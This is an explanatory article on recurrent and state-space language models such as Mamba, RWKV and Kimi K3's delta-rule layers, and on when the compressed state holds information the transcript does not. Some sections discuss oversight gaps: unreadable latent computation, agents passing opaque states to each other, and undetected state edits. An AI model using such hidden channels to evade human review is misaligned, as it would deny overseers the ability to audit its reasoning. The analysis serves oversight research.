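# State-space and linear-recurrent language models: does the compressed state hold information the transcript lacks?

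## How recurrent language models carry a text forward

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece of it. To do this, the network needs a record of what came earlier. Most current language models are transformers, which keep a separate entry for each earlier piece of text, so the record grows with the text. State-space and linear-recurrent models, such as Mamba, RWKV and DeltaNet, instead keep the record in a fixed-size array of numbers. Each new piece of text changes the array, and the model predicts the next piece from the array rather than from the earlier text itself.

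A fixed-size array takes little memory, but it is lossy because the same quantity of numbers has to represent a text of any length. People also can't read it directly. Much of the practical supervision of language models consists of people or programs reading what a model wrote. Whether that is enough depends partly on whether the array can hold information the text lacks, and judging that requires knowing how the array is computed.

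### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

Language models work on tokens, which are short strings such as words, parts of words or punctuation marks. Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has a vocabulary of about 160,000 tokens, according to its model card, *Kimi K3*. At each step, the model gives a probability for every token in the vocabulary, a sampling program picks one, and that token joins the text before the next step. The transcript is the complete, ordered list of tokens the model has received or produced. It includes the system prompt (the standing instructions from whoever deploys the model), any reasoning the model writes before its answer, and the output of any tools it calls.

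Inside the network each token starts as a vector, a list of numbers from a lookup table (7,168 numbers in Kimi K3). The vector then passes through a stack of layers. In the usual design a layer reads the vector, computes a change and adds the change back:

xₗ₊₁ = xₗ + fₗ(xₗ)

Here xₗ is the vector that enters layer l, and fₗ is that layer's computation. Researchers call this running vector the residual stream, and each token position has its own. After the last layer, the network turns the residual stream at the newest position into one score per vocabulary token. The softmax function then converts the scores to probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing it by the sum of the exponentials.

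Kimi K3 modifies the addition. Its 93 layers are grouped into eight blocks. *Kimi K3*, a walkthrough from the developers of SGLang, a program for running language models, describes each layer's input as a weighted mixture of the token's starting vector, the summed outputs of earlier blocks and the running sum within the layer's own block. The mixture uses only vectors from a single token position, so it carries nothing from one token to the next.

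A layer usually has a feed-forward part, which works on each position by itself, and a mixing part, which brings in information from earlier positions. Transformers and recurrent models can be almost identical except in the mixing part.

### Attention and the key-value cache

The mixing part of a transformer is attention. From the residual stream at each position, three learned matrices produce three shorter vectors: a query, a key and a value. The key works like a label on an entry, the value is the content of the entry, and the query is a search term. At token t the layer compares its query with the key of every token i up to and including t, and averages the values according to how well they match:

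score(t, i) = qₜ·kᵢ / √d

weight(t, i) = exp(score(t, i)) / Σⱼ exp(score(t, j))

oₜ = Σᵢ weight(t, i) vᵢ

Here d is the length of the key, and oₜ is the output the layer passes on. A layer runs many copies of this computation, called heads, in parallel, and each head has its own matrices. Kimi K3 has 96 heads per layer, with keys and values of 128 numbers each.

Keys and values of earlier tokens do not change when new tokens arrive, so the software that runs the model stores them in a key-value cache and only appends to it. The cache keeps a separate entry for each earlier position, and attention can pick out any one of them. If a sentence contains "cat" and later "it", the query at "it" can put nearly all its weight on the entry for "cat". However, each new token requires a pass over the whole cache. SGLang puts the total at about N²/2 comparisons for a text of N tokens, with memory that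 grows in proportion to N.

For a model of Kimi K3's shape, storing ordinary keys and values would take 24,576 numbers per token in each layer. Kimi K3's attention layers instead use multi-head latent attention (MLA), which stores one compressed vector of 576 numbers per token and reconstructs the keys and values from it. Even then, by SGLang's estimate, a version of the model with MLA in all 93 layers would need about 105 gigabytes of cache on one graphics processor (GPU) for a million-token request.

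### Replacing the cache with a matrix

Linear attention gets rid of the growing store by removing the exponential from the formula above. SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3* (2026), a primer on the model's architecture, goes through the algebra. Without the softmax, the output at token t is a plain sum of values, each multiplied by the match between its key and the current query:

oₜ = Σᵢ vᵢ (kᵢᵀqₜ)

The brackets can move. Since vᵢ(kᵢᵀqₜ) equals (vᵢkᵢᵀ)qₜ, the query comes out of the sum, and what remains inside depends only on keys and values that have already arrived. Call that sum S:

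Sₜ = Sₜ₋₁ + vₜkₜᵀ

oₜ = Sₜqₜ

The expression vₜkₜᵀ is an outer product, a table in which the entry at row a and column b is the a-th number of the value times the b-th number of the key. With keys and values of length d, the matrix S has d × d entries at token 10 and d × d entries at token 10 million. It is a recurrent state in its simplest form: a fixed-size array that the layer updates at each token and carries to the next. (SGLang's walkthrough writes the same matrix transposed, with rows and columns swapped.)

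With this formula, S gives exactly the output that the full list of keys and values would give. Softmax attention cannot be regrouped this way, because exp(q·k) does not split exactly into a finite-size piece for the key and another for the query, so the layer has to keep each key until the query arrives. Linear attention's simpler formula is more limited, because S has no axis for token position and each readout mixes everything the layer has ever written.

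A state of two rows and two columns is enough to show the mixing. Suppose the layer writes two pairs, with keys at right angles to each other:

- k₁ = (1, 0), v₁ = (3, 1)
- k₂ = (0, 1), v₂ = (2, 5)

The first write, v₁k₁ᵀ, is the matrix with rows (3, 0) and (1, 0). The second, v₂k₂ᵀ, has rows (0, 2) and (0, 5). Their sum S has rows (3, 2) and (1, 5). Reading with the query q = k₁ multiplies S by (1, 0) and gives (3, 1), which is v₁. Reading with k₂ gives (2, 5), which is v₂, so the four numbers in S store both associations exactly.

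If the second key is instead (0.6, 0.8), it still has length 1 but overlaps the first, with k₁·k₂ = 0.6. The second write becomes the matrix with rows (1.2, 1.6) and (3, 4), and S becomes the matrix with rows (4.2, 1.6) and (4, 4). Reading with k₁ now gives (4.2, 4) instead of the stored (3, 1). The excess, (1.2, 3), is 0.6 times v₂. Reading with k₂ gives (3.8, 5.6), which is v₂ plus 0.6 times v₁. Each read returns the stored value plus the other value multiplied by the dot product of the keys, a leak that SGLang calls crosstalk.

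Despite this crosstalk, the state still contains v₁ in full. Querying with k₁ returns a blend, but the query (1, −0.75) is at right angles to k₂ and still matches k₁ with strength 1, so reading the same matrix with it gives (4.2 − 1.2, 4 − 3) = (3, 1), the original value. With a third key in the same two dimensions, this recovery generally fails because a 2×2 matrix has room for only two independent directions.

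### Decay and the selection gate

Plain linear attention never removes anything. Over a long text the entries of S pile up, and old writes interfere with new ones indefinitely. The simplest remedy is to shrink the whole matrix a little before each write:

Sₜ = αSₜ₋₁ + vₜkₜᵀ, with α between 0 and 1

If the state is multiplied by a constant α at each token, information written n tokens ago is scaled by αⁿ. At α = 0.99, it falls to half strength after 69 tokens and below one per cent after 460. But because α is constant, information about a person's name fades at the same rate as information about a stray comma.

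Mamba, the best-known state-space model, makes the decay depend on the input. State-space models come from control theory, where a state h changes continuously under its own dynamics and under an input x. A text arrives in discrete steps, so the layer needs a step size, and the step size turns out to be the useful knob. In general form the update and readout are

hₜ = Aₜhₜ₋₁ + Bₜxₜ

yₜ = Cₜhₜ

Aₜ sets what happens to the old state, Bₜ where the input goes, and Cₜ what the layer reads out. Lahoti, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Mamba-3*, set out the version that Mamba-2 uses, in which the matrix Aₜ reduces to a single number αₜ:

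hₜ = αₜhₜ₋₁ + ΔₜBₜxₜ, where αₜ = exp(ΔₜA) and A is negative

The network computes the step size Δₜ, which is the selection gate, from the residual stream at the current token's position. Δₜ controls both how much of the old state the layer keeps and how strongly it writes the new input. With A = −1 and Δₜ = 0.01, the layer keeps 99 per cent of the old state and writes the new input with a weight of 0.01, so the token barely changes the state. If Δₜ = 2, it keeps about 14 per cent and writes with a weight of 2, so the token replaces most of the old state. In every layer above the first, the residual stream already contains material from earlier tokens, so the gate can depend on them as well as on the current token.

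State-space models are closely related to linear attention. Lahoti and colleagues point out that C corresponds to the query, B to the key and x to the value. One Mamba-2 head handles P input channels that share a gate and B, so its state is an N × P matrix, where N is the length of B. Setting every decay factor to 1 and folding Δₜ into B gives linear attention.

Their own model, Mamba-3, changes the update in ways that leave the state a fixed-size array. It adds a term for the previous token's input:

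hₜ = αₜhₜ₋₁ + βₜBₜ₋₁xₜ₋₁ + γₜBₜxₜ

A number λₜ between 0 and 1, again computed from the input, divides the weight between the last two terms, and setting λₜ = 1 gives the Mamba-2 update. Mamba-3 also rotates pairs of numbers in the state by an angle that depends on the token, whereas Mamba-2 can only shrink the old state. Mamba-3 can also write several inputs per step through a matrix product. This adds computation without enlarging the state, and it takes little extra time because reading and writing the state takes longer than the arithmetic. With these changes, Mamba-3 at state size 64 matched the prediction quality of Mamba-2 at state size 128. State size alone is therefore a poor guide to how much use a model makes of its state.

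RWKV, the work of an open-source community, has kept a matrix of the same kind in each head since its fifth version. Its update has the form

Sₜ = Sₜ₋₁Diag(wₜ) + vₜkₜᵀ

Diag(wₜ) multiplies each column of the matrix by its own decay factor, so some columns can fade within a few tokens while others persist for thousands. In the fifth version, these factors are learned constants. From the sixth version on, the network computes them at each token, as Mamba does with its gate, and the seventh version adds a correction step like DeltaNet's.

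### The delta rule

Decay removes old content regardless of what it is. A text may say that Zhang San lives in Beijing and, some pages later, that he has moved to Shanghai. In SGLang's account of this example, a linear-attention state that receives both facts under the same key returns a blend of the two cities. Decay would weaken the Beijing fact, but also every other fact in the state.

DeltaNet looks up the old entry first. Before writing, the layer reads what the state currently returns for the new key, subtracts that from the new value, and writes only the difference:

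Sₜ = Sₜ₋₁ + βₜ(vₜ − Sₜ₋₁kₜ)kₜᵀ

The number βₜ, computed from the token, sets the size of the correction. If the key has length 1, reading with the same key afterwards gives (1 − βₜ) times the old value plus βₜ times the new one. Shanghai therefore replaces Beijing completely when βₜ = 1, and the stored value does not change when βₜ = 0.

SemiAnalysis derives the rule from a different starting point, which explains the name "delta". It treats S as a small model that should return vₜ when given kₜ, and measures the model's error as half the squared distance between Sₜ₋₁kₜ and vₜ. One step of gradient descent on that error, with step size βₜ, gives the formula above. Linear attention also follows from a gradient step, but on an objective that rewards alignment between Skₜ and vₜ without limit, so its matrix can keep growing.

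With β = 1, the delta rule makes the newest association correct but can disturb older ones, as the overlapping keys from the 2×2 example show. After the first write, S has rows (3, 0) and (1, 0). Reading with k₂ = (0.6, 0.8) gives (1.8, 0.6), although the layer has not yet written anything under that key. This differs from v₂ by (0.2, 4.4). The layer writes the full difference along k₂, and S then has rows (3.12, 0.16) and (3.64, 3.52). Reading with k₂ now returns v₂ = (2, 5) exactly. Reading with k₁ returns (3.12, 3.64), which is still wrong but closer to the stored (3, 1) than the (4.2, 4) of plain linear attention.

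It also does nothing about old content that no later key happens to touch. Gated DeltaNet therefore shrinks the whole state by a factor αₜ before making the correction, and Kimi Delta Attention (KDA), the recurrent layer of Kimi K3, gives each key channel a decay factor of its own. In two steps:

S′ = Sₜ₋₁Diag(αₜ)

Sₜ = S′ + βₜ(vₜ − S′kₜ)kₜᵀ

*Linear Attention Architectures* (2026) notes that KDA becomes Gated DeltaNet if all the entries of αₜ are equal. Kimi K3 also limits the decay so that each channel keeps at least e⁻⁵, or about 0.7 per cent, of its content at every step, according to SGLang. This limit is for numerical stability on the hardware, and a few consecutive steps at the limit would still erase almost all of a channel's content.

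KDA is still limited because βₜ controls both how much of the old association to erase and how much of the new value to write. *Gated DeltaNet-2* (Hatamizadeh, Choi and Kautz, 2026) gives the two operations separate controls. The paper addresses how to edit a compressed memory "without scrambling existing associations", which the 2×2 example above shows happening on a small scale.

Given a token's keys, values and gates, each of these updates is linear in the old state, which lets training software process many tokens in parallel. Linearity also makes it possible to trace a written value through the text. Every decay and correction between token s and token t acts on a value written at s, so its strength and direction at t depend on the tokens that followed it. Most transformers mark each token's position explicitly, but Kimi K3 has no position encoding. SGLang attributes the model's ability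 to track word order and distance to the decays and corrections that accumulate in the KDA layers.

### How large the state is

Kimi K3 contains both kinds of memory, which allows a direct comparison within one model. Moonshot AI's model card lists 69 KDA layers and 24 attention layers, with 96 heads. The remaining dimensions come from the released configuration file, as shown on SemiAnalysis' model page, *Kimi K3*.

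Each KDA head has a state of 128 × 128 = 16,384 numbers. With 96 heads in each of 69 layers, the states total 108,527,616 numbers. Each of the 24 attention layers adds 576 numbers to the cache per token, for a total of 13,824 per token.

| Tokens in the transcript | Numbers in the recurrent state | Numbers in the key-value cache |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 108.5 million | 13.8 million |
| 100,000 | 108.5 million | 1.38 billion |
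| 1,048,576 (the maximum) | 108.5 million | 14.5 billion |

SGLang's memory measurements match this count. It reports about 54 megabytes of state per request on each of eight GPUs, which equals 108.5 million numbers at four bytes each, divided by eight. It reports 27 kilobytes of cache per token on each GPU, or 13,824 numbers at two bytes each. The KDA layers also store the last three queries, keys and values, because a short filter blends each new one with the three before it. This small buffer adds about 7.6 million numbers, regardless of the text's length.

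At 1,000 tokens, the compressed state is almost eight times the size of the cache. The two are equal at about 7,850 tokens, and at 100,000 the cache is nearly thirteen times the size of the state. The crossover comes this late partly because MLA compresses the cache heavily. An ordinary attention head with keys and values of 128 numbers would store 256 numbers per token, so one KDA head's state, which has to hold everything the head carries forward even from a million-token text, takes up as much room as 64 tokens of ordinary cache.

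Because a recurrent model overwrites its state in place, its state at token 10,000 does not contain the state at token 5,000, whereas a key-value cache for 10,000 tokens includes the cache for the first 5,000. Two conversations that begin with the same long document can therefore share the document's cache, but if they shared one recurrent state, the first to continue would overwrite the state the other needs. SGLang, a widely used serving program, saves read-only snapshots of the state and gives each conversation a private copy to modify. SemiAnalysis reports that vLLM, another such program, saves a snapshot every 32,000 tokens and at the end of each prompt. In practice, then, a server running a recurrent model does not use constant memory, and it keeps states from only a few chosen points in the text.

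### Where recurrent layers are in use in 2026

Models with recurrent layers and no attention exist mainly at research scale. Lahoti and colleagues compared pure Mamba-3 models with transformers and other recurrent designs, training them all identically on 100 billion tokens of web text. At 1.5 billion parameters (the learned numbers of the network), the strongest Mamba-3 variant beat the transformer by 2.2 percentage points and Gated DeltaNet, another recurrent design, by 1.8 in average accuracy on standard language tasks. These margins are respectable, but they may not hold at the scale of Kimi K3, which has nearly 2,000 times as many parameters.

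The large models are hybrids, which mix recurrent layers with attention layers. Moonshot AI first tested this design on a smaller model. In *Kimi Linear*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained a hybrid of KDA and MLA layers with 48 billion parameters, 3 billion of them active per token. They report that it outperformed a model that used only MLA and was trained with the same recipe, while needing up to 75 per cent less key-value cache. The cache is smaller because three of every four layers don't keep one.

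Kimi K3 repeats that pattern at 2.8 trillion parameters. Every fourth layer is an attention layer, with one more at the top. Moonshot AI's launch post, *Kimi K3* (2026), ranks the model behind Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in overall performance and ahead of the other models tested. Recurrent layers therefore now do most of the sequence mixing in a model close to the frontier. Lahoti and colleagues cite large hybrids from Moonshot AI, NVIDIA, Tencent and Alibaba's Qwen team. NVIDIA's Nemotron line, which now includes Nemotron 3.5, pairs Mamba layers with attention, and Raschka's *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes* reports that GLM-5.3-Flash also has KDA layers. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not publish the layer composition of their flagship models, so outsiders cannot tell whether those models use recurrence.

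A hybrid model always keeps a record of the past in its attention cache as well as in its recurrent state. A fact that has faded from all 69 KDA layers of Kimi K3 may still be in the cache of the other 24 layers, stored under its own position, where a later query can find it. Raschka reports that Moonshot AI's later Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights were released on 4 November 2026, keeps the 69 KDA layers but uses sparse attention in the other 24. For each query, a learned index selects at most 2,048 earlier positions for those layers to attend to. The unselected positions remain stored and can be selected at the next token.

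## When the tokens fix the state, and when they do not

Each update of a recurrent state uses only the old state, the current token's vector and the learned weights. Any earlier material in that vector came from the same tokens, so tracing the updates back to the start of the text gives

Sₜ = F(θ, S₀, x₁, …, xₜ)

Here Sₜ stands for the states of all layers together, θ for the weights, S₀ for the starting state (normally all zeros), x₁ to xₜ for the tokens, and F for the whole chain of updates. Anyone with the weights, the starting state and the transcript can run F again to recompute the state, which is called replay.

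If the formula holds, the state contains no information that the transcript lacks. But several common ways of running a recurrent model violate one of the formula's assumptions.

### What zero conditional entropy means

Conditional entropy measures how uncertain an observer remains about one thing after learning another. For a state S and a transcript X, in bits, it is

H(S | X) = −Σₓ p(x) Σₛ p(s | x) log₂ p(s | x)

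The outer sum runs over possible transcripts and the inner sum over possible states. If a transcript left two states equally likely, its inner sum would equal one bit. When F fixes the state, one state has probability 1 and all others have probability 0. Since log₂ 1 = 0, every inner sum is 0, and so H(S | X) = 0.

The state then adds nothing about any other quantity either. Let Y be something an overseer would like to know, such as a user's secret or a plan encoded in the state. For someone who already has the transcript, the state adds

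I(S; Y | X) = H(S | X) − H(S | X, Y)

bits about Y. This cannot exceed H(S | X), so it is also zero. If the state does encode a plan, the network computed that plan from the transcript.

This result has three limits. It applies only to an observer who has the weights and the starting state, which a customer of a closed model does not. It ignores how much compute F takes and how hard its output is to interpret, so we can conclude little from it about an observer who can't rerun the model on the text. It also does not hold in reverse, since H(X | S), the uncertainty about the text for someone who has only the state, can be large.

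### Sampling

Language models usually pick tokens at random, but the tokens still fix the state because the next update receives only the chosen token. Suppose the network gives "yes" a probability of 0.6 and "no" a probability of 0.4, and the sampling program draws a number between 0 and 1 and picks "yes" if the number is below 0.6. Draws of 0.25 and 0.5 both produce "yes", so both lead to the same state.

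A replay feeds the model the tokens recorded in the transcript instead of sampling again, so it needs neither the random numbers nor the sampler's settings.

Servers have to keep the state consistent with the text. In speculative decoding, a procedure that uses little compute proposes several tokens, and the main model checks them together. *KVBuffer* (Zou and Zhong, 2026), a paper on serving linear-attention models, describes how existing servers compute a temporary state for each proposed token, then keep the one that matches the accepted text. If a bug left a rejected token in the state, the state would hold information that the transcript lacks.

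Yu, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested replay in *GDNShift* while working on how to move a running conversation from one server to another with identical weights. In two tests with Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small hybrid model, the first server generated 80 tokens from a 2,048-token prompt. The second server read the prompt, took in the generated tokens one at a time and continued for 256 steps. Its recurrent state, attention cache and scores for the whole vocabulary matched those of an uninterrupted run bit for bit. The two tests covered only one small model and one type of GPU, but they show that the formula can hold exactly on real hardware.

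This kind of replay is slow because it repeats the original generation step by step. Yu and colleagues tested a 1.3-billion-parameter Gated DeltaNet model with a 128-token prompt and found that the user's wait grew from 3.5 to 24.5 seconds as the number of generated tokens rose from 128 to 896.

### Transformers and fed-back activations pass the same test

A transformer's key-value cache is also a function of the tokens, because each key and value depends only on the weights and the tokens up to its position. Therefore, the conditional entropy of the cache given the transcript is zero too.

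In plain linear attention, the matrix S and the full list of keys and values give the same output, so a server can keep either. For short texts, Zou and Zhong have the server keep the list, which saves memory traffic as long as the text has fewer tokens than each key has entries. The server can compute S from the list when the text gets longer.

In COCONUT, a latent reasoning design from Meta, the network feeds its own activations back in as the next input, with no token in between. It computes the first fed-back vector, z₁, from the tokens, z₂ from the tokens and z₁, and so on. The network samples nothing between these steps, so every vector is a function of the tokens, the weights and the number of latent steps. Given these, the vectors' conditional entropy is also zero.

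Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, nevertheless regards large latent reasoning models as especially concerning for oversight, because they could do a lot of computation that nobody can read. The state of every deterministic network is a function of its tokens, including the networks that worry people most, so this property can't separate safe designs from worrying ones. Redwood Research proposes measuring the longest chain of computation that passes through no readable text. This measures how much computation goes unwritten, rather than whether the state holds information that the tokens lack.

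Anyone who wants to show that a recurrent state holds information the transcript lacks has to find a premise that fails.

### Starting states other than zero

The premise about the starting state is the easiest to break. In state tuning, RWKV users freeze the weights and train the starting state, S₀, by gradient descent on examples of the behaviour they want. The server loads the resulting small file before the first token, which can give the model a style or task that does not appear in the prompt.

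A model of Kimi K3's shape would have 108.5 million adjustable numbers in its starting state. Replaying the transcript from zeros instead would produce the wrong state, and an auditor could not tell why from the text. Once the auditor has the file containing the starting state, the conditional entropy is zero again. But the file works like an unreadable system prompt, and there may be no sentence with the same effect.

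For the delta-rule layers, the algebra shows what happens to such a state over time. Unrolling the update gives

Sₜ = S₀M₁M₂…Mₜ + (everything written since)

where Mₜ = Diag(αₜ)(I − βₜkₜkₜᵀ) combines the decay and the correction at token t. In the lowest layer the gates and keys depend only on the tokens, so the decays simply wear the starting state down. In higher layers the effect can last longer, because a different readout below changes what those layers write. The starting state may also have changed which tokens the model produced, and those remain in the transcript.

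Trained starting values can also be part of the model's weights. *ParaTTT* (Loo, Tumma and colleagues, 2026) replaces the matrix S with a small neural network that keeps learning as it reads. This network's weights are the sum of a trained part, which is the same for every text, and a changing part, which starts at zero. In a 340-million-parameter model, giving the network's output layer trained starting values lowered perplexity, a measure of prediction error, from 32.6 to 29.1 on LAMBADA, a word-prediction test. The paper reports only one training run per version, so the size of the gain is uncertain. Replay still works for this design, since anyone with the model's weights also has the starting values.

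Transformers have a close counterpart in prefix tuning, which trains keys and values for positions that correspond to no token.

### States that outlive their text

An application may cut old messages to save space, or a user may ask it to delete one. The recurrent state has no separate entry for the deleted message. In the 2×2 example with keys at right angles, the state has rows (3, 2) and (1, 5), and reading it with k₁ returns (3, 1) even after the sentence that wrote this value is deleted from the text. Subtracting v₁k₁ᵀ would remove the value from the toy state, but in a real model later corrections and higher layers have already mixed its effects into other writes.

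The reliable way to remove a passage's influence from the state is to replay the remaining text from the starting state, or from a snapshot taken before the passage. Qureshi (2026), in *Information Limits of Replay-Free Recurrent State Migration*, warns that a saved summary of past inputs is no substitute for deletion or access control. Deletion is easier in a transformer but still incomplete. The server can drop the deleted tokens' cache entries, but the entries for later tokens came from layers that had already attended to the deleted tokens.

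The same problem arises in everyday use of reasoning models. Some chat formats drop the model's reasoning from earlier turns before the next turn begins. If the server continued from the latest state, the dropped reasoning would still influence the answers.

The usual method of storing snapshots prevents this. SGLang files each snapshot in a tree under the sequence of tokens that produced it, and a new request can start from a snapshot only if it begins with those tokens. If the old reasoning has been removed from a conversation, the conversation matches the tree only up to the point where the reasoning began, so the server restores an earlier snapshot and reads the rest again. With this kind of lookup, a reused state remains a function of the new request's transcript.

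### States that travel

The lookup by tokens does not prevent a mismatch between state and transcript if a program saves the state under a name and loads it into another session. The receiving session's transcript may begin with "Continue", while its state reflects fifty pages from someone else's session. The conditional entropy of the state can be large given only the receiving session's transcript, but it is zero given both sessions' transcripts.

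Engineers already work on moving states between machines. Yu and colleagues compared several methods, including sending a snapshot of the whole state and sending a compact log of the keys, values, decays and write strengths for the receiving server to apply in order. Across 120 configurations, the log reduced the average interruption from 791 to 150 milliseconds. In their setting the conversation's tokens move with the state, but the same methods would also work for two agents that exchange states and no text.

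Such agents could pass on far more data in a state than in a token. A token from Kimi K3's vocabulary of about 160,000 can carry at most 17.3 bits, or a little over two bytes, while the model's recurrent state takes up 434 megabytes at four bytes per number. Text cannot fill all of that raw space with usable content, but the gap is still very large. Redwood Research counts stored opaque memories and opaque messages between agents as part of one unbroken chain of unreadable computation. A human with every agent's transcript could still replay everything if the logs record which state went where and when.

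### Edits, and text that readers do not see

Someone with access to the server can also change the numbers in the state directly. Adding (−3, 3)k₁ᵀ to the same 2×2 state changes its rows to (0, 2) and (4, 5), so reading with k₁ returns (0, 4) instead of (3, 1). The transcript does not change. Replaying the transcript produces the old state, so comparing the replay with the live state would reveal the edit, but only if somebody has kept the live state or the token probabilities computed from it. The same person could alter a transformer's cache just as easily.

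In many products the gap arises simply because the reader sees only part of the transcript. The operator may hide the system prompt, and the interface may hide the reasoning or show a summary of it. If an operator uses one of two system prompts with equal probability, and the visible conversation gives no clue which one the model read, the state carries one bit that the visible text does not. A text-only log is also not enough to replay a conversation with images in Kimi K3, which converts images into vectors that enter the network alongside the token vectors.

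This problem also occurs in transformers, since one with a hidden system prompt has the same bit in its cache. In both cases, the auditor needs the full transcript. For an auditor who has it, the only disadvantage of recurrence is the time it takes to replay the transcript.

### Rounding

So far F has been computed in exact arithmetic. Computers round after each operation, so the order of operations can change the result. In bf16, a 16-bit number format common in language models, neighbouring numbers just above 256 are two apart. Adding 1 to 256 gives 257, which rounds back to 256, so (256 + 1) + 1 = 256. Adding the ones first gives 256 + (1 + 1) = 258.

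Recurrent layers have several mathematically equivalent forms that add things up in different orders. Zou and Zhong distinguish a recurrent form, which updates the state at every token, a parallel form, which works directly from all keys and values, and a chunkwise form in between. For plain linear attention, the chunkwise form updates the state once every m tokens:

Sₜ = Sₜ₋ₘ + Σᵢ vᵢkᵢᵀ, summed over the last m tokens

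Servers generally read a prompt many tokens at a time and generate the answer one token at a time. Replaying the whole conversation as one long prompt therefore does the sums for the answer in a different order from the original run. Yu and colleagues traced one such difference to a matrix multiplication in the first layer, before any recurrence. With identical inputs, the batched and single-token computations disagreed in 92 of 131,072 output numbers, by at most 0.016. Their bit-for-bit match depended on running the generated tokens through the same single-token path as the original run.

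These differences need not build up in the state. Zou and Zhong tested random inputs with the dimensions used in Qwen3-Next, another hybrid, and found that the states from the parallel and recurrent forms differed by about 0.14 per cent on average after both 16 and 1,024 steps. Decay probably helps, since it shrinks old rounding errors along with old content. On 1,000 school mathematics questions, the chunkwise form scored between 94.1 and 94.9 per cent, depending on the chunk length, and the recurrent form scored 94.5 per cent.

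Individual tokens are more sensitive to rounding than average scores are. Loo and colleagues ran Gated DeltaNet in bf16 over real documents, once chunk by chunk and once token by token, and compared each run's top-ranked token at each position. The two runs agreed at 99.0 to 99.3 per cent of positions, which is one disagreement every 100 to 140 tokens. A long answer would therefore probably contain several places where rounding could have changed it.

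Whether a rounding error changes a token depends on how close the choice was. If the program always takes the highest-scoring token (greedy decoding) and rounding moves each score by at most ε, the choice can change only when the top two scores lie within 2ε of each other. With random sampling, the token changes only if the random number falls between the old and new positions of a boundary between tokens. If rounding moves the boundary between "yes" and "no" from 0.6000 to 0.6001, one draw in 10,000 gives a different token.

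The other requests on the server can affect the result too. According to *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026), fast GPU programs choose the order of summation by the shape of the data, so the same prompt can produce different text alone and in a batch, even under greedy decoding. The effects on whole answers are large:

- *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) reports that a 7-billion-parameter transformer, run in different hardware and batch configurations, gave diverging answers to over 90 per cent of a set of mathematics problems in bf16, and to 2.2 per cent in a 32-bit format.
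- Du and Khan (2026), in *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, switched between two 16-bit formats on the same hardware. Across six models, between 49 and 100 per cent of prompts led to different outputs.

These percentages come from generating the text again, which is a much harsher test than replay. As *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) points out, a single changed token permanently separates two outputs, so any comparison after that token is between different texts. A replay feeds in the recorded tokens even where its own arithmetic would have produced different ones, so both runs process the same text. Rounding can therefore change which transcript is generated, but replaying an existing transcript still produces a state close to the original.

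Strictly speaking, rounding makes the conditional entropy positive, because the last digits of the state depend on things like the batch, which the transcript doesn't record. Those digits reflect how the server scheduled its work. Programs that sum in the same order for every batch remove this source of variation.

ParaTTT is a more serious exception because the difference is part of its design. Training and prefilling its memory exactly would take too much computation, so the model reads prompts with an approximation and generates with the exact update. Loo and colleagues compared the two methods on the same 4,000-token documents, and their 1.3-billion-parameter model ranked the same token first at only 89.5 per cent of positions. Varying the accuracy of the approximation during training raised this to 94.5 per cent. Even in exact arithmetic, the tokens alone don't fix the state of such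 a model, because the state also depends on which tokens the model read as a prompt and which it generated.

### Old states under new weights

The last premise is that the weights stay the same. Developers may update the model partway through a conversation. If the server keeps the old state, later states depend on both sets of weights and on when the switch happened. Replaying the whole conversation under the new weights alone gives a different state.

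Anyone who still has the transcript can compute that state by replay. Qureshi asks what is possible without the transcript, when only the old state remains. The smallest example has a state of one number and a constant decay λ. After two inputs the state is

h = λx₁ + x₂

With λ = 0.5, the inputs (2, 1) and (4, 0) both give h = 2. If λ changes to 0.9, the first history should give 0.9 × 2 + 1 = 2.8 and the second 0.9 × 4 = 3.6. But any conversion program that receives only the old state gets 2 in both cases, so it must give the same answer for both. The best single answer is 3.2, which is wrong by 0.4 in each case.

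Even a better program could not tell the two histories apart, since its input no longer distinguishes them. The old model could merge them because both led to the same future outputs under its weights, but under the new weights those outputs differ. For linear models, Qureshi shows that exact conversion from the old state alone is possible only if the new model also merges every pair of histories that the old one merged.

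The remedy is to store something extra before the update arrives. In the example it is enough to keep x₁, because x₂ is then h − λx₁. In general, exact conversion for every permitted change can require almost the whole input history. Approximate conversion is much cheaper. If the error only has to shrink like the (k+1)-th power of the size of the weight change, a model with d numbers in its state and one input number per step needs at most kd extra numbers, and nobody has to know in advance how the weights will change. With k = 1, for instance, halving the change cuts the error to about a quarter, and the extra memory is as large as the state itself. (The bound assumes that the inputs can drive the state in every direction.)

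The experiments suggest that the practical loss varies widely. Qureshi trained five small language models with 64 numbers in the state and changed their weights while they were processing text. Keeping the old state left an error of about 3 per cent in the state but hardly affected the predictions. A simple learned translation from old states to new ones cut the error to 0.23 per cent without extra memory. This is consistent with the impossibility result, which concerns the worst pair of histories, because a translation can still do well on the histories that usually occur. The models also had a direct path from input to output, which made their predictions less dependent on the state.

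By contrast, on a synthetic task without that path, combining new weights with the old state produced an average prediction error of 0.375, worse than the 0.134 from not updating the model. Full replay under the new weights brought the error close to zero. The results varied widely between the five fitted models, so the averages are rough.

The theorems cover linear models in which the update changes only how the old state carries over. A new version of Kimi K3 would also compute different keys, values and gates in dozens of layers. The proofs also allow the inputs to be any real numbers, so x₁ and x₂ can always shift to compensate for each other. But tokens come from a finite list, and in a trained model two different token sequences may never produce exactly the same state. The old state would then still distinguish every history in principle, although the differences could be too small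 for the hardware to store.

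## How much text a fixed-size state can hold

Replay works because the transcript determines the state, but it may be impossible to recover the transcript from the state, because compression can be lossy. A compression is lossy, or many-to-one, if at least two different texts end in the same state. Such a pair is called a collision, and a mapping without collisions is injective.

The data processing inequality describes the loss in bits. Suppose some fact Y, such as the writer's intention, influenced a text X, and a network with fixed weights then computed the state S from X alone. In that case

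I(Y; S) ≤ I(Y; X)

where I, the mutual information, is the number of bits that one quantity gives about another. Because the state adds nothing about Y for someone who already has the text, the text's information splits into two parts:

I(Y; X) = I(Y; S) + I(Y; X | S)

The last term cannot be negative. It equals the number of bits about Y that the text contained and the state lost. Computing on a text can therefore make information easier to use, but it cannot create information about what produced the text.

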